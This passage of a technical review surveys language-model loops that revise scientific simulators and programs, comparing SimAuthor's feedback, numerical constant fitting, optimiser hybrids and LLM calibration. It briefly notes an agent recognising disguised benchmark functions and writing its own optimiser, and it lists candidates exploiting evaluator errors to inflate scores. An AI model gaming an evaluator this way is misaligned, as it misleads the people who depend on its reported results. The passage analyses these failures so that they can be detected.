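A crash log is the most specific of these and the easiest to act on. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) attaches a note to each program that fails, recording the problem it failed on, the type of failure and a suggested repair. The note can include the error message or a list of the constraints the program violated, and the harness adds it to the prompt whenever it selects that program again. The system also asks the model to write programs that stop with an informative error when they are about to fail.

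Code that runs may still simulate the wrong thing. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a simulator of flow through porous rock. The simulator finishes a run only if its solver converges and conserves mass to within a set tolerance, so a completed run rules out many mistakes. But a user's description usually leaves some choices open, and several choices can each produce a valid simulation. If the language model leaves a setting at the simulator's default, that choice does not appear in the model's log of assumptions, so a reader of the log cannot tell that there was a choice to make.

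*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) checks the physics separately once the code runs. Its agent builds engineering models of solid structures in the program Abaqus. After each step, it reads numbers such as the type and count of mesh elements, then renders the model and checks the image for things that are hard to judge from numbers, such as the direction of a load. It also records every failed repair so that it does not repeat one. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems. In both this system and the porous-rock system, the language model sets up a simulation from a description and does not fit it to measurements, so the feedback concerns whether the set-up is right.

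Traces of a program's internal behaviour can connect a mismatch with data to a particular line of code. In *Simthesizer*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to extend a simulator that predicts how many requests a language-model server can handle. One extension covered speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in a single pass. The new simulator overestimated throughput by 13.4%, and the error could have come from scheduling, memory, the network or the computation itself. The trace showed that the code used the correct number of positions to check only in the large model's final layer and a smaller number in every other layer, so it left out some of the work. After Codex corrected this, the simulator underestimated total throughput by 4.7%. This was one representative run, and it went well partly because a real server was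 available to measure.

Signed errors often need some interpretation before they suggest an edit, so several harnesses have a model write a diagnosis first. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives a model residual statistics and prompts it to identify the current equation's main deficiency, the regions where it does worst and the kind of term that might help, concentrating on structure rather than parameter tuning. In *DrSR* (2025), one model studies the data with the residual beside each point and updates a written summary whenever a candidate beats the best score so far. A second model uses the summary when it proposes equations. Errors broken down by group can also help a language model that only chooses constants.

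A harness can also use fixed rules to choose what to change. *CellScientist* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on statistical programs that predict how cells respond to a drug without simulating any mechanism. Its rules use the pattern of errors to decide which of five parts of the predictor to change next. If the program does worse on the 50 strongest responses than on the response as a whole, for example, they select the stage that produces the output. When three candidates could be tried, the rules beat choosing a part at random by 0.036 in correlation with the measured profiles. With ten candidates, in a space of only 768 possible designs, the advantage was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. The rules saved trials but did not lead to a clearly better program. Saving trials would still be valuable if each one were a simulation that took a day.

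Harnesses differ most in how they present earlier edits. According to *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve show the model past programs with their scores, while ReEvo and ShinkaEvolve show written reflections on past attempts. The paper's method works directly from the evaluator's output and the differences between code versions, so it doesn't rely on a model's account of why something worked.

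### How SimAuthor revises a simulator

SimAuthor combines several of these kinds of feedback: a breakdown of the errors, plots of real and simulated signals, and notes on earlier edits that raised the score. Two of its six tasks involve simulating heart sounds, one in ventricular septal defect (VSD, a hole between the heart's lower chambers) and the other in aortic stenosis (AS, a narrowed valve). Another involves breathing sounds in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a fourth involves optical-sensor recordings of the pulse in atrial fibrillation (AF). The other two involve electrocardiograms (ECGs) in long-QT syndrome (LQT) and Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome (WPW), both disorders of the heart's electrical activity. The evaluator has 37 to 96 real recordings for each task, but these sometimes come from very few people (five for AS and 12 for AF).

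Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does all the writing. Without using any recordings, it first produces a "scientific blueprint" of 800 to 1,500 words on the condition, with typical values and advice on simulating it. It then writes the starting simulator in a single call. On each of the next 100 attempts, the harness uses the PUCT rule to choose a candidate, then sends the model that candidate's code, the blueprint, the discrepancy report and a picture of three real and three simulated recordings. The model's instructions are to form one main hypothesis about the discrepancies and change only what is needed to test it.

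The prompt also includes up to eight recent entries from a library of mechanisms. Whenever an edit raises the score by at least 0.02, another call to the model summarises and names the change and saves a piece of the code. One such edit made the pitch of the VSD murmur depend on the severity of the defect and raised the score from 0.363 to 0.497. The model can ignore the entries, but later programs reused 69 of the 86 mechanisms the runs collected.

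The evaluator stays fixed throughout a run. For heart and breathing sounds, it reduces each recording to 14 numbers, 13 that describe the spectrum and one for how often the wave crosses zero. It then makes two histograms of each number, one for the real recordings and one for 100 simulated recordings, and computes their overlap

o = Σ min(p_b, q_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of real and simulated recordings that fall in bin b. The score is the average of the 14 overlaps, so 1 is a perfect match.

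For each of the 14 numbers, the discrepancy report gives the overlap, how far the simulated average has shifted from the real one, and the ratio of the two spreads. The shift and the ratio distinguish errors that can produce the same overlap. If a feature follows a bell curve, an overlap of about 0.3 can mean that the simulated average is two standard deviations off, or that the average is right but the simulated recordings have only a sixth of the real variation. The first error calls for a change to the sound, and the second for more variety among the simulated patients.

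The reports for the other signals differ in how easily a person or a model can act on them. The pulse report compares ten measurements in physical units, such as heart rate and pulse width. For ECGs, a neural network pretrained on heart recordings turns each signal into 1,024 numbers, and the evaluator measures how far apart the real and simulated sets are. The ECG report gives only overall measures of distance and spread, without details about any particular wave or interval.

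### What the report added

Wang and colleagues compared SimAuthor with three other ways of using 100 attempts. Independent sampling writes 100 simulators from scratch and keeps the best. Score-only revision chooses candidates by the same rule as SimAuthor but gives the model only the score as feedback. Strategy revision gives the model the blueprint, the report and the pictures, but it carries forward a written plan instead of code, and the model writes a new simulator from the plan at each attempt.

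| Task | Starting program | Independent sampling | Score-only revision | Strategy revision | SimAuthor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSD | 0.258 | 0.477 | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.587 |
| AS | 0.139 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.412 | 0.557 |
| COPD | 0.165 | 0.391 | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.672 |
| AF | 0.216 | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.801 | 0.738 |
| LQT | 0.286 | 0.418 | 0.532 | 0.554 | 0.568 |
| WPW | 0.364 | 0.456 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.581 |

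The figures for the three revision methods are medians over three seeds. On VSD, revising programs from the score alone did worse than writing 100 unrelated programs without using feedback. A likely reason is that all the revised programs derive from one starting program, whereas sampling starts afresh 100 times. Working from an existing program may be a disadvantage if the model cannot identify its faults.

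SimAuthor has the highest median on five of the six tasks, but it was run with only three seeds per task. On VSD, AS and AF, its worst run beat score-only revision's best. On the other three tasks, the two methods' results overlap, and the best single LQT result from either method, 0.655, came from score-only revision. One of SimAuthor's three VSD runs ended at 0.448, below independent sampling.

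SimAuthor also used about 3.8 times as many tokens as independent sampling, because its prompts are much longer. Wang and colleagues therefore extended independent sampling to 380 programs, and it still trailed SimAuthor on every task.

On AF, strategy revision did best, with a median of 0.801. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pulse report made this possible, because a discrepancy in heart rate or pulse width translates fairly directly into instructions for writing a simulator. When the report is this easy to interpret, keeping the old program seems to matter less.

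Score-only revision lacks the report, the blueprint, the pictures and the library, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. Wang and colleagues also ran SimAuthor without the report. The median final score fell on every task, by between 0.063 and 0.405. The largest drop was on AS, from 0.557 to 0.152, which is barely above the starting program's score. But the AS runs varied. Two of the three runs without a report got stuck at 0.152, while the third reached 0.452, higher than the worst run with a report. On COPD, all three runs without a report beat the worst run with one. On the other four tasks, every run with the report beat every run without it.

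Background knowledge did not make up for the missing error report. Without the report, SimAuthor still had the blueprint and the library, but its medians on AS, LQT and WPW were lower than those of score-only revision, which had neither. A model given extensive background on a disease but no information about how its simulator is failing may add plausible detail in the wrong places.

Removing the library lowered scores by less, between 0.008 and 0.188, and the drop exceeded 0.03 only for VSD and AS. But it slowed progress on all six tasks, as measured by the best score so far, averaged over the 100 attempts.

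The search settings could matter as much as the feedback. Wang and colleagues varied the PUCT constant that controls how often the harness returns to neglected candidates. On VSD, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.10 cut the median from 0.587 to 0.362, about the same as removing the report. On LQT, the same change lowered the median by only 0.020. Switching from Gemini to the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 Pro made little difference on either task, with medians of 0.551 on VSD and 0.598 on LQT.

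### When detailed feedback helps less

Experiments on other kinds of program give more mixed results. *JET* (2026), which evolves programs that direct AI agents, found that adding written diagnostics to a score raised the mean reward on new tasks from 0.6608 to 0.6869. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.02 on one benchmark with detailed error messages and 29.86 when it was told only whether each attempt had passed. On a benchmark of software repairs, the two kinds of feedback gave almost equal scores, 67.00 and 67.33. When the model judged its own attempts without outside evidence, it did worse on both benchmarks than with no revision.

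The clearest null result comes from Zeng and Luo's *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026). They had Claude Opus 5 revise programs that predict the effects of protein mutations, using 36 existing datasets and six rounds of 96 new measurements. Replacing the full diagnostic report with a single score barely changed the main measure of prediction quality (a difference of 0.0006). Asking the model for one recommendation at the start worked about as well as asking after every round. Zeng and Luo caution that their data do not prove the alternatives equivalent.

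Their set-up differs from SimAuthor's in two ways that could explain the contrast. Their model could only change the values of 15 predefined settings, however accurate its diagnosis, whereas Gemini could write any mechanism. Six rounds also leave little time for small corrections to build up.

Stronger models may also use feedback better. Gupta and colleagues found that several language-model agents hardly responded to the results of the experiments they were choosing. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) revisited that finding by having models pick genes to test and hiding the outcomes from them in some runs. Every model tested did worse without the outcomes.

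Partial feedback can mislead a model into treating a few failures as the whole problem. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran 1,750 searches over prompts and short Python functions, mostly with GPT-4.1-mini. One task was to extend a four-line function that converts written durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds. When the model rewrote the original function without feedback, the result was correct on 63.3% of held-out cases. Accuracy fell to 56.2% when the model was shown the first four failures. It wrote code for the formats in those four examples and neglected the others. The same could happen with a simulator if the error report covered only a few of the recordings or features that matter.

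The problem disappeared when each edit built on the best program so far instead of returning to the original. The model still saw four failures at a time, but accuracy on the duration task rose to 96.3%. Once the program handled a case, another failure replaced it, so the model worked through most of the errors over several rounds. Averaged over seven tasks, accuracy was slightly higher with four raw failures (94.6%) than with a summary of every failure (92.8%). This is compatible with SimAuthor's ablation, because every run that built on earlier programs still received concrete failures. Yang and Shi were testing how much evidence the model needs per round, whereas Wang and colleagues removed the discrepancy report altogether.

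### Which edits raised SimAuthor's score

Wang and colleagues checked whether SimAuthor had changed the form of its simulators or mostly found better constants. For each of 18 runs (six tasks with three seeds each), they examined every edit that led from the starting program to the final simulator. They classed 111 of the 138 edits as structural, and these account for 86.1% of the net gain in score.

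After the step that masks the numbers in the code, a language model judged which edits were structural. This model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was different from the one that wrote the simulators. The 86.1% therefore depends partly on its judgement, but Wang and colleagues released the programs and audit records so that others can check it.

Structural edits made up 80% of all edits and produced 86% of the gain. An average structural edit was therefore worth about one and a half times as much as an average change of constants, a smaller difference than one might infer from the 86% alone. The prompt also asked for a scientific hypothesis at every attempt, which encourages new mechanisms over retuning.

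A structural edit usually adds new constants. The change that made the VSD murmur depend on severity set one pair of frequency ranges for mild cases and another for severe ones, which takes eight numbers and a threshold. In the audit, the edit's whole gain of 0.134 counts as structural, but with badly chosen ranges the same edit might have lowered the score, as quadratic drag does when k is 0.1. The audit also covers only the edits that led to each run's winner, so it cannot show how often structural edits failed elsewhere in the search.

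The audit still shows that SimAuthor did more than adjust numbers. Some of the new code clearly adds a mechanism, such as random variation in timing from breath to breath in a COPD simulator. But none of the comparisons tested how far an optimiser could have raised the starting programs' scores by tuning alone.

### Scores on new recordings and other measures

A simulator with a high score may have fitted quirks of a few dozen recordings or of the evaluator. Wang and colleagues checked for overfitting to the recordings by using ones the loop had never used. These came from other patients in the same collections for VSD and AS, and from different datasets for the remaining tasks. They checked for overfitting to the evaluator in the sound and pulse tasks by re-scoring the simulators with pretrained neural networks that were not used in the search.

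| Task | SimAuthor, search score | SimAuthor, held-out score | Starting program, held-out score | SimAuthor, independent network | Starting program, independent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSD | 0.587 | 0.577 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.317 |
| AS | 0.557 | 0.440 | 0.103 | 0.306 | 0.192 |
| COPD | 0.672 | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.561 | 0.152 |
| AF | 0.738 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 0.665 | 0.354 |
| LQT | 0.568 | 0.480 | 0.277 | – | – |
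| WPW | 0.581 | 0.538 | 0.385 | – | – |

SimAuthor's simulators beat their starting programs on held-out recordings for all six tasks and every seed. They also beat the best of 100 independent samples. Overfitting to the search recordings therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

Improvements were not always as large on held-out data. AF had SimAuthor's highest search score, 0.738, and its lowest held-out score, 0.204. The search recordings came from 12 people and the held-out ones from eight others in a dataset of wrist recordings, so differences between patients and between sensors could both have contributed to the drop. The starting program's score also halved on the new data, which suggests that the datasets differ a good deal. Anyone who relied on the search score to judge the simulator for wrist sensors would have greatly overestimated its performance.

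The VSD simulator shows the opposite pattern. Its score hardly changed on new patients, but under the independent network it scored 0.204, below the 0.317 of the program it started from. The search passed over the best of the run's 100 candidates by that measure, which scored 0.789. Some of that gap is luck, since 0.789 is the highest of many values. But the loop evidently produced simulators that score far higher on another reasonable measure, and its own score did not lead it to select them. On the other three tasks, the selected simulator improved on its starting program by the independent measure too.

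Wang and colleagues also gave the ECG simulators a more practical test. They trained a classifier to recognise LQT and WPW from real recordings, then added 300 simulated examples of the condition to its training data. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more true cases with fewer false alarms. On ECGs from an outside dataset, it rose from 0.633 to 0.747 for LQT and from 0.691 to 0.804 for WPW, compared with 0.642 and 0.733 using standard methods of altering real recordings. On patients from the original source, the simulated examples made almost no difference. The classifier used the same pretrained network that had scored the simulators during the search, so the test is not fully independent of the search, and Wang and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of clinical validity.

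The paper also limits its claims about mechanisms. Its tests mostly compare simulated signals with observed ones, and it leaves inferring a patient's condition from a simulator's parameters and predicting the effect of a treatment for later work. It also notes that the model can reduce only the discrepancies that the feedback exposes. For example, the evaluator for heart sounds averages its 14 numbers over the whole ten-second recording, so those averages would barely change if a simulator placed the murmur in the wrong part of every heartbeat. A cardiologist would hear the mistake at once, and the model might notice it in the picture and correct it, but the corrected simulator would score about the same as the wrong one.

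## Leaving the constants to a numerical optimiser

When Gemini adds a mechanism to a simulator in SimAuthor, it also writes the mechanism's constants, and the evaluator scores the two together. A two-level loop separates these tasks. The language model proposes the program's form, and a numerical method searches for the constants that suit that form best before the harness compares it with earlier candidates. Each proposal requires more simulation runs, but a good mechanism can score well without a lucky first guess at its constants.

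### Fitting a form before judging it

Without fitting, a poor guess at k can make the right drag law score worse than the wrong one. When the evaluator compares speeds at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, quadratic drag with k = 0.1 has a root-mean-square error of 6.3 m/s, against 1.1 m/s for linear drag with the best possible c, about 0.39. Fitting k first reverses the ranking, because at k = 0.0245 the quadratic law's error falls to the level of the measurement noise. The linear law's 1.1 m/s is its tuning ceiling, the best score it can reach by adjusting c alone. A tuning ceiling can also help measure how much of a loop's gain came from new structure.

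A golden-section search discards 38% of the remaining range with each run, so it needs about 20 runs to locate a single constant k between 0 and 1 to within 0.0001. Fitting k for each of 100 proposals would take 2,000 runs, or about four weeks of processor time if each run takes 20 minutes. Fitting several constants usually takes more runs, unless the simulator can also compute how its error changes with each constant. When runs are slow, the harness can fit every proposal briefly and continue fitting only the promising ones.

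Judging forms by their fitted scores also favours complicated ones. The law k·vⁿ, with n free, can always fit the measurements at least as well as k·v², and the optimiser will use the extra freedom to fit noise. Well-fitted constants can also make a wrong form accurate, as they did in most of the accurate equations that Li and colleagues' system found. It is safer to compare fitted forms on data the optimiser has not used, or to penalise each extra constant.

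### The Scientific Generative Agent

In 2024, Ma and colleagues built the Scientific Generative Agent, an early version of this design that used GPT-4. One of its tasks was to find the law relating a material's deformation to its stress, given a recording of how the material's particles moved.

The run starts with code for a simple law, such as one for a purely elastic material. An optimiser fits the law's constants, and the harness stores the result in a ranked list. In each round, the harness sends GPT-4 up to five of the best laws so far, with their errors, the simulated particle paths and a record of how the error fell during fitting. GPT-4 analyses these results, then writes a plan and new code. One part of the code computes the stress and another declares the constants, so GPT-4 also decides which numbers the optimiser may change.

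Each round produces 16 new laws. The harness requests four at a low sampling temperature, which makes the model's output less random, and these tend to stay close to earlier laws. It requests the other 12 at a higher temperature to get bolder ideas. The simulator then runs each law and compares the particle positions with the recording. Because the simulator is differentiable, it can calculate how a small change in each constant would affect the error. Adam, a standard gradient method, uses this information to adjust the constants step by step. The harness adds each fitted law to the list and returns the best one after five rounds.

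Ma and colleagues also ran the system without the numerical fitting, so that GPT-4 had to supply the constants itself.

| Material to reproduce | Error with GPT-4's constants | Error with fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear elastic | 90.2 | 0.00005 |
| Plastic | 517 | 0.21 |
| Granular | 83.6 | 0.06 |
| Weakly compressible fluid | 68.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |

These are average squared errors over five runs. The difference is very large, but some of it comes from extra computing, because both versions made the same number of proposals while the one with fitting ran the simulator many more times. Dropping the four cautious proposals per round mattered far less, raising the error from 0.21 to 0.39 on the plastic material and making no difference on the fluid.

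GPT-4 had probably read about all four materials in training. To test whether it was recalling their laws, Ma and colleagues invented a material by mixing the plastic, granular and fluid laws in proportions of 50, 30 and 20%. The system reached an error of 0.0013, against 89 to 105 for three other language-model methods, none of which fitted constants numerically. Recalling a finished law cannot explain this result, but the three laws in the mixture were still textbook laws.

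The method depends on the model writing code that the simulator can differentiate. Many simulators contain random events or abrupt switches that rule this out. Ma and colleagues point out that a gradient-free optimiser should also work, since a proposed law usually has few constants.

### Nine methods on the *autoresearch* script

Karpathy's argument with the Hacker News user who called *autoresearch* hyperparameter tuning did not settle whether a conventional optimiser would have tuned the script better. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in March 2026. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, with three seeds per method and five minutes per trial. Time spent waiting for the language model did not count towards the 24 hours.

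Four of the methods were classical and searched the 14 settings extracted from the script:

- CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the draws that scored well.
- TPE splits past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are much more common among the good.
- SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees.
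- Random search ignores past results.

Another four relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how well untried settings will score. The third was an *autoresearch* agent that could only choose values for the 14 settings, and the fourth could edit the whole script. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. All started from a script that scored about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better.

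| Method | Language model | Best score, mean ± standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| Centaur | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 | 20% |
| TPE | – | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
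| SMAC | – | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | – | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code editing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | – | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
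| Code editing | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 | 19% |

TPE's lead over Opus 4.6 with direct code editing is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference. That is too small to support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that direct code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, even with Opus 4.6. But the freedom to rewrite the whole script gave Opus 4.6 no measurable advantage over an optimiser that could change only 14 numbers and labels. The optimiser relied on some human work, since Ferreira and colleagues chose the range for each setting and Karpathy had already written the important constants as named settings.

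The agent limited to the 14 settings barely improved on the starting script. It took very small steps between trials, averaging 0.06 compared with 0.41 for TPE when every numerical setting was rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference between methods to memory failures, and argue that avoiding them matters more than trying varied settings. Both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search. The Optuna version excludes failed trials from the data given to the model that predicts scores, which may explain its 61% failure rate, but the original design includes them and 48% of its trials still failed. By contrast, CMA-ES and TPE learned which settings were too large.

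However, each failure took less than 30 seconds, so LLAMBO's original design still completed about 258 trials that fitted in memory, compared with about 282 for TPE. The agent with the lowest failure rate was also among the worst methods. A high failure rate is better read as a sign that a method is learning little from its past trials. The same rate would waste far more time in a simulator that crashes only after hours of computing.

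### How Centaur combines the two

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the harness shows the proposal to a language model, along with the centre and overall size of the cloud CMA-ES samples from, a summary of how the settings vary together, the five best trials so far and the last 20 trials. The model may replace the proposal, and the two Qwen models did so 95 to 100% of the time. CMA-ES then updates using the result, whether the settings came from CMA-ES or the language model.

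In one such trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a batch size of 61 and a total batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model switched to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and changed the batch size to 64 and the total batch to 131,072 tokens, both powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised a learning rate. The trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES could have found these values only by chance or from many trials, because it has no information about what the settings mean.

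Centaur with Opus 4.6 has the best average in the study, 0.0029 below TPE. The gap is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs of each method. One of the three CMA-ES runs reached 0.9741 without a language model. When Ferreira and colleagues varied how often the model intervened, the 0.8B model reached 0.9744 when it intervened on 10% of trials, though with only two seeds.

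The clearest result of that experiment is that the model should not choose most of the settings. When the 27B model chose 80% of them, the average score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. Even at the usual 30%, in the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no more productive per trial than the optimiser's.

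Centaur changes only settings. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, which would be a two-level loop like that of the Scientific Generative Agent, but they did not test it.

### Letting the optimiser choose among pieces of code

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to that combination. The researchers took programs that learn to make predictions from tables of data and divided each into up to five parts, such as preprocessing, network architecture and training. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote up to 64 alternatives for these parts, without seeing any of the datasets on which the programs would run. TPE searched for the best parts and numerical settings together.

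They compared this with an ordinary *autoresearch* loop on four datasets, with 50 trials each. Relative to TPE tuning the original program, the loop ended 0.1% behind and TPE with Claude's alternatives ended 1.3% ahead. The loop cost $20 to $50 per dataset in model fees, while writing the alternatives had a one-time cost of about $10 per type of program.

This comparison covers only four datasets, and Sergazinov and colleagues report no spread for it. Their wider test of the method, on 45 datasets, is more informative. For a simple neural network, the alternatives improved results by 3.7% on small regression datasets (where the program predicts a number) and by 0.1% on large ones. For RealMLP, a network whose developers had already tuned its defaults carefully, the alternatives made little difference on regression and lowered performance by 0.8% on medium and large classification datasets.

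Sergazinov and colleagues argue that an agent in a loop settles on too few ideas and tests them inefficiently, one at a time. A further experiment supports the first point. Eight of Claude's alternatives, chosen at random, improved the simple network by 0.4% on average over 18 datasets, and the full set improved it by 1.2%. The winning combination was different for every dataset, so a person could not simply have picked the best alternatives in advance.

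For the falling body, the equivalent would be for a model to write a dozen drag laws and for the optimiser to choose among them and fit their constants. But the model would write every law before seeing any errors, so it could not use the pattern in the residuals that suggests replacing linear drag with quadratic drag. The method suits problems where the plausible mechanisms are well known and the hard part is choosing among them.

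### Giving the agent an optimiser to operate

Centaur consults the language model on a fixed share of trials. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) instead put the language model in charge of the optimiser. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past trials, uses it to predict the score of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and then tries the setting with the most promising combination of score and uncertainty. In their system, Sara, Claude Opus 4.8 can query the optimiser for predictions or suggestions, narrow the search range and override any suggestion before committing to a trial.

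They ran Sara ten times on each problem and compared it with Ax, a standard Bayesian optimiser, and with LLAMBO and Centaur, which used the same language model as Sara. The table gives the median gap between the best result found and the best possible result.

| Problem | Description given | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 settings | No | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
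| Ackley function, 10 settings | No | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Suzuki reaction yield, 6 settings | Yes | 1.3 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Buchwald reaction yield, 6 settings | Yes | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 |
| Network tuning, Dionis dataset | Yes | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

Without any description of the problem, Sara did about as well as Ax. A description of the chemical reaction helped Sara start in a sensible region, and the optimiser then refined the result. Brunzema and colleagues invented the yield formulas, modelling them on known reactions, so general knowledge may help less with real reactions.

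Centaur's poor results are more surprising. On the Dionis problem it did worse than evenly spread sampling, which left a gap of 12.5. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur is slow to adapt because CMA-ES works alone in the opening phase and the schedule is fixed. Centaur's lead on the *autoresearch* script is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on a simulator.

Taking the statistical optimiser away from Sara made it less reliable, especially on random functions with 12 or 16 settings. Brunzema and colleagues had renamed the settings of the standard test functions and moved the optimum, but the agent often recognised the function anyway and used what it knew about it. It also sometimes wrote its own optimiser. A strong coding agent in a revision loop may do the same, which would make the two levels hard to separate unless the harness counts every simulation the agent runs.

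Sara needs a fixed list of settings with known ranges. Brunzema and colleagues leave searches over code edits to later work.

### Language models as calibrators of simulators

These experiments on training scripts and test functions suggest that a language model working alone is a poor choice for finding constants. The cancer simulation in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (July 2026) is an exception. It follows a group of HIV-positive men through a precancerous condition that may clear up or become anal cancer. The task was to choose the yearly probability that the condition clears up in each of ten age groups, so that simulated cancer rates matched published ones.

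The model, Qwen3.6 27B, received a description of the simulator, the meaning and range of each probability, the target rates, and a summary of the source code that it had written beforehand. After each run, the harness added the signed error for every age group. In one log, rates in the first simulation were about 23% too low, so the model lowered all ten probabilities from 0.40 to 0.25. Rates were then 10 to 20% too high, so it raised the probabilities to between 0.28 and 0.33. By the end, every age group was within 0.5% of its target.

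The language model used 16 simulations per calibration. Over ten runs, the study compared it with BAxUS, a Bayesian optimiser that used 110, and Nelder–Mead, an older method that used 486 on average. The language model's median error was 27 times lower than BAxUS's. The error is a sum of squares, so simulated rates were typically about five times closer to the targets. When the probabilities also had to stay level or fall with age, as clinicians would expect, the language model and BAxUS did about equally well. Nelder–Mead did far worse despite using nearly 22,000 evaluations, most of them on combinations that broke this age rule.

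The problem suited a language model because raising a probability always lowers the cancer rate, so the sign of each error shows which way to move. The two optimisers received only the total error. A least-squares method, which uses the separate errors for each age group, would have been a fairer comparison and might not have needed many more runs than the language model. The language model was also four to seven times slower overall than BAxUS, because this simulation takes so little time to run. For a simulation that takes minutes or hours, the language model's smaller number of runs would matter more.

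Dropping the age rule improved the fit, but the best probabilities then jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes little clinical sense. Such jumps improved the score, so both the optimisers and the language model produced them.

*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) gave an agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, a simulator that represents sand as 5,000 spheres. The agent had to reproduce a laboratory compression test on dense sand by adjusting four constants: how loosely the spheres are packed, the stiffness of their contacts, their sliding friction and their rolling friction. It had to match the sand's stiffness to within 25%, its peak strength to within 10%, and its dilatancy (the rate at which it expands as it is compressed) to within 0.10 of the target of 0.67. The agent had the laboratory curves and the software manual,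 wrote the simulation scripts itself, and could inspect any quantity in the simulator.

| Run | Porosity | Contact stiffness (MPa) | Rolling friction | Stiffness error | Strength error | Dilatancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 100 | 0.25 | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| 2 | 0.385 | 180 | 0.25 | +11% | −10% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 180 | 0.50 | −7% | +6% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 200 | 0.50 | −6% | +2% | 0.80 |
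| 5 | 0.410 | 220 | 0.70 | −20% | +2% | 0.73 |

The first run gave a strength five times too high. The agent checked the recorded pressure on the side walls and found that a speed limit in its own script had stopped the walls from moving outwards fast enough. It raised the limit and discarded the run. An optimiser that could change only the four constants would have tried to correct the strength by adjusting friction or stiffness. The agent then loosened the packing to reduce the dilatancy and raised the rolling friction to keep the strength up. It left sliding friction at 0.5 throughout. As instructed, it stopped at the first run that met all three targets, even though that run had the largest stiffness error of the four valid ones.

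Han and colleagues then gave the same task, in a second simulator, to seven language models with three sessions each. Twenty of the 21 sessions met the targets, including all three by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which cost 10 to 13 cents each. The session that failed was the only one in which the model never opened the manual. They did not compare the results with a human expert's calibration, and they report no test of a numerical optimiser, so the experiment shows that current models can do the job, but not that they do it better or with fewer runs than an expert or an optimiser would.

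Nineteen of the successful sessions ended with sliding friction between 0.42 and 0.57, but one session with GPT-6.1-sol met all three targets with a value of 0.90. With four constants and only three loose targets, a good score does not show which value is right. Distinguishing between them would require another laboratory test.

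## Optimising against a flawed objective

In the sand calibration, very different values of sliding friction met all three targets, so neither a longer run nor a stronger language model would have settled which value was right. An objective can mislead a revision loop in at least four ways, and they need different fixes.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The score omits something that matters | The score improves while an unscored quantity gets worse |
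| Different mechanisms fit the data equally well | Candidates with different laws tie on the score and disagree about a new situation |
| The data are few, and candidates fit their quirks | The score drops on new data of the same kind |
| The evaluator has an error that a candidate exploits | The score jumps, and a separately written evaluator does not reproduce the jump |

### What the score leaves out

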